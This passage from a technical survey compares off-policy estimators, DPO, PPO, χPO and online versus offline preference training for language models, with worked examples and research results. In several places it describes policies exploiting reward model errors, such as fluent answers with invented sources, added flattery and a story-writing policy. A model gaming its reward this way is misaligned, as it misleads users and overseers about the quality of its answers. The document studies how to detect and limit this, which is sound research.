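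Dudík and colleagues also worked out the variance. Importance sampling multiplies large weights by rewards, while the doubly robust estimator multiplies them by the reward model's errors, so it is more precise when the errors are smaller than the rewards. In their tests on nine classification datasets, both estimators were unbiased, and the doubly robust one had the lower overall error. The direct method, which used a simple linear model, had a much larger bias. But each dataset had between 4 and 26 possible actions, and the old policy chose among them uniformly at random, so the weights were known exactly and never exceeded 26.

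### The correction in the A/B/C example

In the A/B/C example, the direct method estimates the current policy's value as 1.55, but the true value is 0.05. Only type C, the fluent answers with invented sources, has a nonzero residual, $-0.5 - 2 = -2.5$. Type C answers have a weight of 30 and make up 2% of the old responses, so the correction averages $0.02 \times 30 \times (-2.5) = -1.50$, which exactly cancels the direct method's error.

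The table adds standard errors for 1,000 old responses, assuming that the labels contain no noise and the developer can sample and score as many new responses as needed.

| Estimator | Average estimate (truth 0.05) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 1.55 | near 0 |
| Importance sampling | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Doubly robust | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Importance sampling, weights capped at 5 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
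| Doubly robust, weights capped at 5 | 1.30 | 0.06 |

The doubly robust estimate is unbiased but almost five times as noisy as plain importance sampling, because the large weight on type C multiplies the reward model's error of 2.5 instead of the true value of −0.5. If the reward model had scored type C at −0.4, an error of 0.1, the doubly robust standard error would have been about 0.013, one fifth that of importance sampling.

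Capping the weights harms the doubly robust estimator more than it harms importance sampling. With a cap of 5, the correction shrinks from −1.50 to −0.25 and the estimate is 1.30, with a small standard error that makes it look trustworthy. Capped importance sampling is off by only 0.25 because it doesn't use the reward model's bad scores. The capped doubly robust estimator relies more on the reward model where the weights are largest, which is on the responses that optimization has made common.

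A small dataset can have the same effect without a cap. If it happens to contain no type C, every residual is zero, so the estimate is 1.55 and nothing in the sample shows that a correction is missing.

### Estimating how often the policy wins

Preference datasets contain comparisons, not a label for each response. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, therefore estimate how often people would prefer a response from the current policy to one from the policy that wrote the dataset. Let $z$ be 1 if the annotator preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat g(y,y')$ be a preference model's probability that $y$ beats $y'$. For each stored pair, the estimator computes

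$$\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,y_1)+\hat g(y,y_2)\big] \;+\; \frac12\big(\hat w(y_1)-\hat w(y_2)\big)\big(z-\hat g(y_1,y_2)\big)$$

and then averages over pairs. The part before the plus sign is the direct method, which compares new responses from the current policy with both stored responses. The rest is the weighted residual. The estimator uses each pair twice, once as $(y_1,y_2)$ with label $z$ and once in reverse order with label $1-z$, which lowers the variance.

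The weights are also less extreme here than in the weighted preference loss. That loss multiplies two weights for each pair, but here one response still comes from the data policy, so each term has only one. Pairs of two type C answers, which had a weight of 900 in the loss, drop out because the difference between their weights is zero.

In the A/B/C example, if the better response always wins and ties count as half, the current policy's true win rate against the data policy is 28%. The direct method estimates it at 86%. The correction averages −58 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9 points for 1,000 pairs.

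Xu and colleagues prove that the bias again depends on the product of the errors in the preference model and in the data policy's probabilities. If either the model or the probabilities are correct, the mean squared error goes to zero as the number of pairs grows. If both improve fast enough with more data, the estimator is asymptotically as precise as any well-behaved estimator can be.

They tested this on movie reviews. A language model fine-tuned on reviews completed five-word openings, and a sentiment classifier determined the true preferences by picking the more positive completion. They trained a second policy on those preferences with DPO, and its true win rate against the fine-tuned model was 0.681. They used random numbers between 0 and 1 as the wrong preference model, and took the wrong probabilities from the language model before fine-tuning. The table shows root mean squared errors,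 converted from their mean squared errors for a 7-billion-parameter model, so 0.1 means the estimated win rate was typically off by about 10 percentage points.

| Preference model | Data policy's probabilities | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

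The ordering supports the theory, since one correct model is much better than none. But the error in the second row should approach zero, and it levels off at about 0.13. Between 2,000 and 3,000 pairs, the mean squared error fell by only 1%, whereas it would have fallen by a third if it came only from sampling noise. The most likely cause is that Xu and colleagues capped the weights at 100, which leaves a bias that more data can't remove.

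In the bottom row, with 3,000 pairs and wrong probabilities, the correction made the estimate slightly worse than no correction. Random preferences average 50%, so the direct method alone would have given an estimate of about 0.50. That estimate is off by 0.18 if 0.681 is also roughly right for the larger model (Xu and colleagues give the figure for a smaller one).

The policy in this test had also learned from the gold preferences. It could not exploit the preference model inside the estimator the way a policy exploits its reward model in ordinary RLHF.

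### Training on the corrected estimate

Xu and colleagues' Doubly Robust Preference Optimization (DRPO) trains a policy to maximize the estimated win rate minus a KL penalty. At each step, the current policy writes two or three new responses per prompt, and the preference model compares them with stored ones. The residuals then adjust the update, so if the annotator preferred a stored response that the preference model expected to lose, the update makes that response more likely.

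On Reddit summarization with a 1-billion-parameter policy, DRPO beat PPO, DPO and seven variants of DPO, with win rates of 57.5% to 98.5% against the variants. On a dialogue dataset with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and a Bradley-Terry reward model, DRPO won 57% of comparisons with PPO and was about level with DPO. It beat both when it used a more general preference model, which can represent preferences that a single score cannot. GPT-4o mini judged these comparisons, with instructions to favor the shorter of two clear summaries. In a further test on general instructions, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, DRPO did about as well as the DPO variants designed for noisy labels. No people rated the responses in any of these tests.

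These are good results for the method as a whole, but they don't show that the correction works as the theory describes. The theory assumes that no weight exceeds some constant, and the bound doesn't specify how it depends on that constant. In the A/B/C example the constant is 30, and for long responses it can be far larger.

The algorithm can't use weights like that, so it clips them to between 0.04 and 2.5. In the A/B/C example, this reduces the weight on type C to a twelfth of its correct value, so the estimated win rate falls from 86% to 82% instead of to 28%. Xu and colleagues say they chose the range to keep the weights near 1 and limit the variance, and they acknowledge that variance may remain a problem when the two policies differ substantially. With weights this close to 1, DRPO mostly corrects the preference model's errors on the old responses.

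The dialogue results suggest the same thing. A strong correction should make the choice of preference model less important, yet DRPO performed on par with DPO under one preference model and clearly better under another. Xu and colleagues mainly compared DRPO with other methods. Running DRPO without the residual term would measure the correction's contribution more directly.

Even perfect weights can't correct an error on a kind of response that the dataset lacks. Suppose the current policy learns to end its answers with flattery that the data policy never produced. The estimator can evaluate these new responses only through the preference model's predictions. No stored pair contains flattery, so there is no residual to weight, and any error in those predictions remains. The doubly robust estimator therefore reduces to the direct method on such responses, which are the ones a reward model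 is most likely to get wrong.

### What happens when both models are slightly wrong?

Xu and colleagues made their wrong models very wrong, whereas a developer is more likely to have two reasonable but inexact models. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2008) simulated this case for a survey that half of the people don't answer. The task was to estimate the population's average answer, which was 210. The average among those who answered was 200.

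The simulated analyst had two models, one to predict a person's answer and one to predict whether the person would respond. Both used distorted versions of the true variables but looked fine by the usual checks. Each model's fitted values had a correlation of about 0.9 with the correct model's fitted values. The table gives the errors over 1,000 simulated surveys of 1,000 people each.

| Method | Root mean squared error | Median error |
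|---|---|---|
| Prediction only, slightly wrong | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| Weighting only, slightly wrong | 12.10 | 2.80 |
| Doubly robust, only the prediction model wrong | 1.75 | 1.02 |
| Doubly robust, only the response model wrong | 1.49 | 0.80 |
| Doubly robust, both slightly wrong | 157.21 | 5.32 |

With one correct model, the doubly robust estimator worked as intended. With two slightly wrong models, it was far worse than the prediction model alone. Its root mean squared error was 12.96 with 200 people and higher in larger surveys. A few people who responded had tiny estimated probabilities of doing so, which gave them enormous weights, and a larger survey is more likely to include such a person. The typical result was also bad, as measured by the median error. Kang and Schafer tried other ways of combining the two models, some much more stable, but none beat the slightly wrong prediction model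 on its own.

James Robins, who had helped develop doubly robust methods, replied with Sued and other colleagues in *Comment* (2008). They blamed the highly variable weights in this simulation and noted that they had warned about such weights in earlier publications. They accepted that plain prediction may be preferable in such cases.

Weights for whole responses usually vary far more than those in the survey, so the warning applies more strongly to language models. This doesn't mean a developer should trust the direct method, because Kang and Schafer's prediction model was good and the people who didn't answer were not very different from those who did. Neither condition holds when a reward model scores responses from a policy that has been optimized against it.

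*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) ran a similar comparison on language models. Five policies answered 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. A Llama model served as the data policy, and the others included a larger model and one that gave deliberately unhelpful answers. A cheap judge scored every response, and the researchers calibrated it on a subset of the gold scores, which came from GPT-5. They checked how often each estimator ranked two policies correctly.

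The direct method was right 94.4% of the time and the best doubly robust estimator 94.1%, although the researchers had expected the doubly robust estimator to do better. Without smoothed weights, it was right only 79.1% of the time. Importance sampling was close to chance at 47%, even after smoothing raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the data to over 80%. Smoothing made the weights more even, but few of the old responses were typical of the new policies. The computed probabilities were also unreliable. For a copy of the data policy, every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size 100%, but the effective sample size was 26%.

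### A few labels on the policy's own responses

All these difficulties come from the weights, and a developer who can collect new labels doesn't need any. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large set of model predictions with a small set of trusted labels from the same source. For a policy, that means scoring $N$ of its responses with the reward model, asking people to label another $n$, and computing

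$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(x_j,y_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r(x_i,y_i)-R_i\big)$$

This is the doubly robust estimator with every weight equal to 1, since the current policy wrote both sets of responses. It is unbiased however poor the reward model is, because the labels measure the reward model's average error on the responses in question. The 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat V \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(r-R)}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(r)}{N}}$$

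The second fraction is negligible when the reward model can score many responses, so the precision depends on how consistent the reward model's errors are. If it overrated every response by exactly 3 points, one noise-free label would be enough to correct the estimate.

In the A/B/C example, 60% of the current policy's responses are type C, so even a small sample of its responses will almost certainly include some. Labeling about 14 sampled responses estimates the policy's value as precisely as the doubly robust estimator did with 1,000 labels on old responses. With 200 labels on the new responses, the standard error is 0.09.

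The reward model is so bad here, though, that the developer would do better to ignore it and average the 200 labels alone, which gives a standard error of 0.05. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this weakness of the original method by tuning how much the predictions count. In effect, it multiplies the scores by a factor estimated from the data, and a factor of 0 leaves only the labels. For the A/B/C policy, the best factor is negative, about −0.94, because responses with higher scores tend to be worse.

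A respectable judge may still save few labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance for yes-or-no labels, such as whether a response beats a fixed alternative. With unlimited judge verdicts and $n$ human labels, the formula reduces to

$$\frac{\text{disagreement rate} - (\text{judge's bias})^2}{n}$$

Suppose people approve 60% of a policy's responses, the judge approves 70%, and the two disagree on 20%. The numerator is $0.20 - 0.10^2 = 0.19$, compared with $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ for human labels alone. Adding this 80% accurate judge therefore helps only about as much as collecting a quarter more human labels.

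The residuals can also be used for a simple audit of the judge. Landesberg and Narayan recommend labeling 50 to 200 responses from each new policy and testing whether the average residual is zero. Their calibrated judge passed this test for three of the four new policies. On the unhelpful policy, it overrated responses by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gold labels again came from GPT-5, so the audit would have missed any error that GPT-5 shared with the judge.

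These intervals assume that the labeled responses are a random sample. If a developer labels the most suspicious responses, or chooses what to label next based on earlier results, the ordinary formula no longer holds. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most such methods assume a sampling scheme fixed in advance, and develops a method for rankings in which earlier votes determine which models people compare next.

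Correcting the average score doesn't fix the reward model for training. Subtracting 1.50 from every score in the A/B/C example would make the average right, but type C would still score highest, so the policy would learn the same thing as before. Training needs a correction that differs between responses. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) builds such a correction into the DPO loss. The method computes the loss on many pairs labeled by an AI judge, uses a smaller set with human labels to estimate how much the AI labels distort the loss for each candidate policy, and subtracts this estimated distortion. In experiments on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, the results came close to those from training entirely on human labels.

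If different models wrote the two sets of pairs, the correction again needs importance weights, with one ratio for each response in the pair. If the same model wrote both, every weight is 1, but that model is typically the policy before training. The human labels then correct the judge's errors on the initial policy's responses, and the developer has no labels for what the policy writes later.

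## Is it riskier to optimize on a fixed preference dataset or on fresh samples?

Researchers disagree about whether training a policy with PPO against a reward model fitted to a fixed preference dataset is online or offline. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) calls it online because the policy trains on its own responses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues call it offline because every label comes from the original dataset. To compare the risks, it helps to consider the source of the responses separately from the source of the judgments.

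| Training setup | Example | Where errors enter | What can reveal them during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored responses, stored labels | DPO | Wrong labels, and the policy's extrapolation to responses that the dataset lacks | Held-out pairs, but only for the kinds of response already in the dataset |
| New responses, frozen reward model | PPO, online DPO | The reward model's extrapolation, which the policy can learn to exploit | Not the score, but someone can read the new responses |
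| New responses, new labels | Repeated rounds of labeling | The judges' own mistakes, and changes in the policy between rounds | Disagreement between the new labels and the reward model |

In most experiments, fresh samples have produced better policies than a fixed dataset, even when the reward model learned from the same labels. But with fresh samples, the policy can also find the reward model's errors, as Raychev and colleagues' story-writing policy did.

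DPO doesn't search in this way, but it optimizes just as strongly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that a DPO policy is always the exact optimum of the penalized objective under its own implicit reward. A PPO run may stop long before it reaches a rare response that its reward model overrates, but a DPO policy already reflects any errors in its implicit reward. Because DPO never samples from the policy, nothing in training corrects that reward when it is wrong about a new response.

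### What does DPO do with responses it has never seen?

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy, which also wrote the dataset, gives 49.5% probability to each of $y_1$ and $y_2$ and 1% to $y_3$. The dataset is small and happens to contain no $y_3$. Annotators prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. With $\beta = 0.2$, the DPO loss is lowest when

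$$0.2\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right] = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = e^5 \approx 148$$

Because the loss requires nothing else, a policy that writes $y_1$ 99.3% of the time, $y_2$ 0.7% of the time and never $y_3$ satisfies the condition. So does one that writes $y_3$ 90% of the time, $y_1$ 9.9% and $y_2$ 0.07%. Both have the same loss on the dataset.

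Which of these policies training finds depends on how the model generalizes. If each response had its own logit, DPO would raise the logit of $y_1$, lower the logit of $y_2$ and leave the logit of $y_3$ unchanged, and the share of $y_3$ would fall to about 0.2%. But a language model uses the same parameters for all its responses. Suppose training can only change how strongly the policy favors a confident tone, and that $y_2$, $y_1$ and $y_3$ have confidence levels of 0, 1 and 2. Multiplying the ratio of $y_1$'s probability to $y_2$'s by 148 then also multiplies the ratio of $y_3$'s probability to $y_1$'s by 148. After training, the policy writes $y_3$ 75% of the time, $y_1$ 25% and $y_2$ 0.2%.

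The preferred response has lost half its probability. Several research groups have seen DPO reduce the probability of both preferred and rejected responses in real models. Song and colleagues use a similar three-response example to show that this can be desirable. The response missing from their dataset is the best one, so DPO improves on its data by extrapolating correctly. If the missing response is bad, the same extrapolation is overoptimization, but the loss on the dataset is the same in both cases.

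A separate reward model doesn't automatically solve this. If it can also use only confidence, it will score $y_3$ one point above $y_1$, and the exact solution of the penalized objective will again assign 75% to $y_3$. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves more generally that RLHF and DPO return the same policies if the policy and the reward model can express the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. So any advantage of RLHF must come from departures from these assumptions in practice.

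### Global and local coverage

One such departure is that reward models give bounded scores. Song and colleagues define two kinds of coverage, assuming that the dataset's responses come from the reference policy. Global coverage requires every policy's importance weight to be at most some constant $C_{\text{global}}$ on every response. Local coverage requires this only of policies within a set KL divergence of the reference policy, with a constant $C_{\text{local}}$ that is never larger than $C_{\text{global}}$ and can be much smaller.

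They prove that DPO needs global coverage. Without it, a policy can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference policy even if its implicit reward is accurate on the dataset's responses. In the three-response example, suppose the reference policy never writes $y_3$, and the implicit reward is too low by 0.1 on both $y_1$ and $y_2$. With $\beta = 0.2$, their combined probability is $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%, so the other 39% has to go to $y_3$.

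PPO needs only local coverage, provided the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$. PPO estimates the KL divergence on the policy's own samples, so a policy that starts writing $y_3$ pays a penalty for it. DPO's loss includes the ratio to the reference policy only for stored responses. Song and colleagues show that the RLHF policy's divergence can't exceed $2R'/\beta$, and they bound each method's shortfall from the best policy, up to a constant factor:

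$$\text{DPO: } C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{RLHF: } C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the reward, implicit or explicit, on the dataset's responses.

These results show a difference in kind, but the guarantee for RLHF is weak in practice. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the divergence can be as high as 20 nats. A policy could stay within that limit while always giving an answer that the reference policy writes once in 485 million responses. Song and colleagues acknowledge that $C_{\text{local}}$ can be exponentially large. The result for DPO shows that a bad policy can have a low loss, but it doesn't show that training will find one.

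Experiments by Song and colleagues give more practical support. Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) adds a KL penalty to DPO, estimated on new samples from the current policy, which need no labels. On Reddit summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO reduced the final divergence from 69 to 49 nats and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, DPO lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. So some of DPO's risk comes from not sampling at all, and unlabeled samples can reduce it. HyPO still did worse than PPO on summarization in the results they cite for comparison.

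### Errors in the reward and errors in the reference policy

Xu and colleagues, whose doubly robust algorithm appeared earlier, also derive bounds for PPO and DPO. Leaving out constants and a smaller term, the shortfall from the best possible expected reward is at most

$$\text{PPO: }\ \beta + \sqrt{\frac{v}{n}} + \|r - r^*\|$$

$$\text{DPO: }\ e^{-c/\beta} + \frac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}} + \left\|\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_{\text{data}}} - 1\right\|$$

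Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $v$ measures the complexity of the set of possible policies, $c$ is a constant, and the double bars denote a root mean squared error. PPO's last term is the reward model's error, which stays above zero if the model is misspecified. DPO's last term is the mismatch between the reference policy in its loss and the policy that generated the data. A developer who runs DPO on a public dataset generated by other models could therefore have a large error that more data of the same kind won't remove.

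DPO can still be affected by reward errors, even though its bound has no separate term for them. Xu and colleagues assume that the set of possible policies includes the best one, and that no policy in it has an importance weight above some constant. The second assumption rules out policies that move to responses the dataset lacks. The bound is therefore compatible with Song and colleagues' result, since they also prove that DPO works under global coverage. Both of Xu and colleagues' formulas are upper limits, so they don't determine which method will do better on a given task.

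### Penalizing rare responses more heavily

A chi-squared penalty, as explained earlier, limits large importance weights much more strictly than a KL penalty does. Huang, Zhan and colleagues build one into DPO with a small change to the loss. They call the result chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO. With $z = \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the implicit rewards are

$$\text{DPO: } \beta\log z \qquad\qquad \chi\text{PO: } \beta\,(z + \log z)$$

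The logarithm keeps an ordinary KL penalty, which the derivation needs, and the extra $z$ adds the chi-squared penalty. With $\beta = 0.2$, a response reaches 148 times its reference probability at an implicit reward of 1 under DPO, compared with an implicit reward of about 31 under χPO. χPO also clips the difference between two implicit rewards.

In the three-response example, suppose both methods extrapolate in the same way and estimate the rewards of $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ as 1, 0 and 2. DPO gives $y_3$ a probability of 75%, while χPO gives it 5.7% and gives $y_1$ 91%. The value of this caution depends on what $y_3$ is really worth:

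| True reward of $y_3$ | Reference policy's average | DPO's average | χPO's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, as estimated | 0.52 | 1.75 | 1.02 |
| −1 | 0.49 | −0.50 | 0.85 |

χPO gives up much of the possible gain in return for protection against a bad extrapolation. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that its shortfall against any comparison policy depends on how well the dataset covers that policy. For DPO, it can depend on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent. The best choice of $\beta$ for χPO depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know. They also prove that no algorithm can give a guarantee of this kind for general preferences, such as ones where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

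The two methods were compared on Reddit summarization with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table gives win rates against a baseline, judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three seeds.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
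| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At its best setting, DPO performs about as well as χPO. But χPO degrades much less at bad settings, which matters to a developer who can't measure true quality and so can't tell which settings are bad. Its win rate also fell, though, by 8 points between two and four passes at $\beta = 0.05$. The row-by-row comparison slightly overstates χPO's advantage, because χPO adds its penalty to the KL penalty and so regularizes more strongly at the same $\beta$.

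Another approach is to give each stored response its own target probability, as *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) does. Pairwise losses learn only from differences between responses, so they do not constrain the overall probability of the stored responses, as the three-response example shows. Computing the target probabilities requires the normalizing constant in the exact solution of the penalized objective, which DPO avoids by taking differences. Estimating this constant directly would take around $10^{40}$ samples if rewards were normally distributed and $\beta$ were 0.1. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* replaces each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. Quantiles are uniformly distributed, so the constant is $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$.

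With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that beats all the reference policy's responses gets a target of 10 times its reference probability, which is the maximum however large the raw score. A middling response gets about one fifteenth of its reference probability. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, the method reached an average pass rate of 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO. However, it needs a reward for each response, and if a learned model supplies that reward, the model's errors on the stored responses affect the targets.

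Methods that make DPO robust to distribution shift don't necessarily address new responses. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) protects DPO against changes in the mix of user groups, the prompts and the labels, but it leaves the distribution of response pairs unchanged because the pairs in an offline dataset are fixed. A policy trained this way may handle new users better, but the method doesn't account for the new responses that the policy generates.

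### What did the comparisons find?

Several studies in 2024 compared training on fixed and fresh responses, and they mostly favored fresh ones. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) was the most controlled. It used the same loss, IPO, a relative of DPO, for offline and online training. The offline version trained on stored pairs. The online version trained on pairs sampled from the current policy and labeled by a preference model trained on the same stored pairs.

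On all four datasets, the online policies reached a higher peak win rate than the offline ones, as measured by a gold preference model, and usually did better at the same KL divergence. Tuning doesn't explain the gap, because the offline results came from a search over training settings, while the online results used a single configuration. Both kinds of policy eventually overoptimized, so avoiding fresh samples doesn't prevent overoptimization.

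In these experiments, the offline policies were better than the online ones at classifying which of two stored responses was preferred, but they wrote worse responses. A developer who tracked DPO training by accuracy on held-out pairs could therefore see accuracy rise steadily while the policy's own responses got worse. Neither larger policies nor a different type of loss removed the gap in response quality. Offline training did improve with a dataset of responses similar to those of the initial policy, which imitates the first stage of online training.

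Two other studies from 2024 reached compatible conclusions. Shusheng Xu and colleagues' *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* found that PPO did better than DPO. According to Song and colleagues, the paper's theoretical argument was that the policies RLHF can return are a subset of those that minimize the DPO loss, and that RLHF rules out some undesirable ones. But the comparison changed the loss as well as the source of the responses. Tajwar and colleagues' *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* concluded that fresh samples help most when the highest-reward responses lie outside the dataset. It recommended combining fresh samples with a contrastive loss like DPO's.

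### Why would a reward model help if it adds no information?

These results are puzzling because a reward model fitted to the dataset can't contain more information about preferences than the dataset and the pretrained model do. Sampling from the policy adds no human judgements either. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* investigates this puzzle with experiments on Reddit summarization. The researchers used the DPO loss throughout and changed only the training pairs. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the best and worst.

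Before preference training, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model won 26.2% of comparisons with human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4o. One pass of DPO on the human-labeled pairs raised this to 49.7%, and a second pass raised it to 52.2%. The online version reached 56.1% with the same number of updates as one pass of DPO. A round of online training starting from the DPO policy reached 59.3% with no further human labels.

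The researchers argue that this is because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A simple function takes fewer examples to learn, so the reward model can learn the annotators' standard from limited data. In their view, the reward model helps because training against it narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple standard. DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the preference pairs but aren't optimal for any simple standard.

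They tested this on two tasks where judging should be about as hard as writing. When the summaries had only two words, online training raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%. When the reward was word overlap with a hidden human summary, online training didn't help (0.352, against 0.354 for DPO). Both results match the hypothesis's predictions, but other explanations remain possible. For example, two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement.

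Explicit reward models also ranked responses better than implicit rewards. Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that the implicit reward generalizes less well to unfamiliar responses, but in the newer experiments it was already worse on familiar ones. At 1.4 billion parameters, the explicit reward model assigned held-out human preferences an average likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward. The explicit reward model was also better at picking the best of 25 samples from either the fine-tuned or the DPO policy. Some of the difference that Lin and colleagues attributed to shift may therefore exist before any shift occurs.

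Song and colleagues' explanation is probably part of the answer too, but not all of it. The online and offline runs in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* used the same penalty and still differed, and adding a KL penalty to DPO hadn't closed the gap with PPO. The experiments provide less evidence about long training, because each batch of samples came from a policy that hadn't yet trained against the reward model. They show the benefit of fresh samples before a policy has had much chance to exploit the reward model.

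### When fresh samples don't help

More recent work has found exceptions. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO for two rounds. In each round, the preference pairs came either from UltraFeedback, whose responses other models had written, or from the model being trained. The same preference model labeled both kinds, so the source of the labels can't explain the differences. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

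| Pairs in round 1, then round 2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Dataset, dataset | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Dataset, own responses | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own responses, dataset | 36.4 | about 22 | 5.7 |
| Own responses, own responses | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

Llama always gained more from its own responses. Zephyr did best when it trained on the dataset first and then on its own responses, and worst when it used only its own. Phi-2 did worse when it trained on its own responses in the first round, but its results all fall within about 2 points of each other, so they may be mostly noise.

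Sun and colleagues propose that alignment has two stages, in which a model first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer and later needs high-quality ones, which a good model can write itself. This fits the two models' training, since the Llama model had already been through extensive post-training and the Zephyr model had only had supervised fine-tuning. A model can't learn from its own samples to do something it never does. After one round on the dataset, Zephyr's answers were more than twice as long on average, so it may have picked up a more thorough style that its own samples lacked.

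Training on fresh responses can also make a model worse if the labels are too crude. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) used pairs of a model's own responses to train it to answer questions about images. When they chose the pairs by outcome alone, the model's scores fell on all three benchmarks, and its average dropped from 81.1 to 75.8. When a judge scored the responses against a checklist written for each question, the average rose to 82.7. Both runs used the model's own responses, so the harm came from how the researchers chose the pairs. Coarse labels can miss differences in reasoning and completeness, so a response that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning may count as a good example.

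### Which conditions favor which method?

A fixed dataset is a reasonable choice if its responses are better or more varied than the policy's own, as they probably were for Zephyr. The risk is lower if the reference policy wrote the responses, training is short and the penalty is strong. A fixed dataset is also the natural choice if the developer has no reliable reward model, since training on fresh samples with bad labels can be worse than no further training. But the developer can't judge the result by the loss or by accuracy on stored pairs, and if they don't check samples from the trained policy, users may be the first to see a bad extrapolation.

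Training on fresh responses with a frozen reward model has the advantage when the policy already writes some good answers and judging answers is easier than writing them. The reward model can then give high scores to good answers that aren't in the dataset and low scores to bad ones that DPO would ignore. Mathematics with checkable answers is a favorable case, and Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge stayed well calibrated there for 100 steps. The risk grows as training continues, so long runs need an independent measure of quality.

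Of the three options, only collecting new labels on new responses can correct a reward model's mistake about something the policy has just learned to do. These labels are worth their cost when training is long, when the policy has moved far from the dataset, or when a rare kind of bad answer would do serious damage. They help only if the judges can see what is wrong with the response.

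## How can a reward model be checked and updated as its policy changes?

New labels on new responses can correct a reward model, but they are expensive and soon go out of date. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the language model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. As new versions came out, the developers collected new batches of human preferences and retrained the reward model on all the batches so far. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on four batches from late 2024, which gives an idea of how soon labels go out of date.

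| Newest batch in the training data | September | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The reward model's accuracy was 10 to 16 points lower on the next batch than on the newest batch in its training data. Retraining restored its accuracy without lowering it on older batches. The policy's change probably did not cause the whole drop, because users' conversations also changed, but the developers kept the annotation guidelines nearly constant.

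### Before training

A developer can rule out some problems before the first update. The reward model should start from the same fine-tuned model as the policy and learn from prompts similar to the policy's, since Malik and colleagues' policies did worse when either differed. The developer should also test the reward model on pairs of responses from the initial policy instead of relying on a benchmark score.

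Best-of-$N$ selection is then an easy way to preview the effects of optimization. For a few hundred prompts, annotators compare the highest-scored of $N$ responses with a random response from the same policy. Raising $N$ from 4 to 16, 64 and 256 increases the upper bound on the selected responses' KL divergence from the initial policy from 0.6 to 1.8, 3.2 and 4.5 nats. The Bradley-Terry formula converts each score gap into a predicted probability that the highest-scored response wins. If the average prediction rises from 80% to 95% while the actual win rate stays at 70%, the score gains from stronger optimization come mostly from reward model errors.

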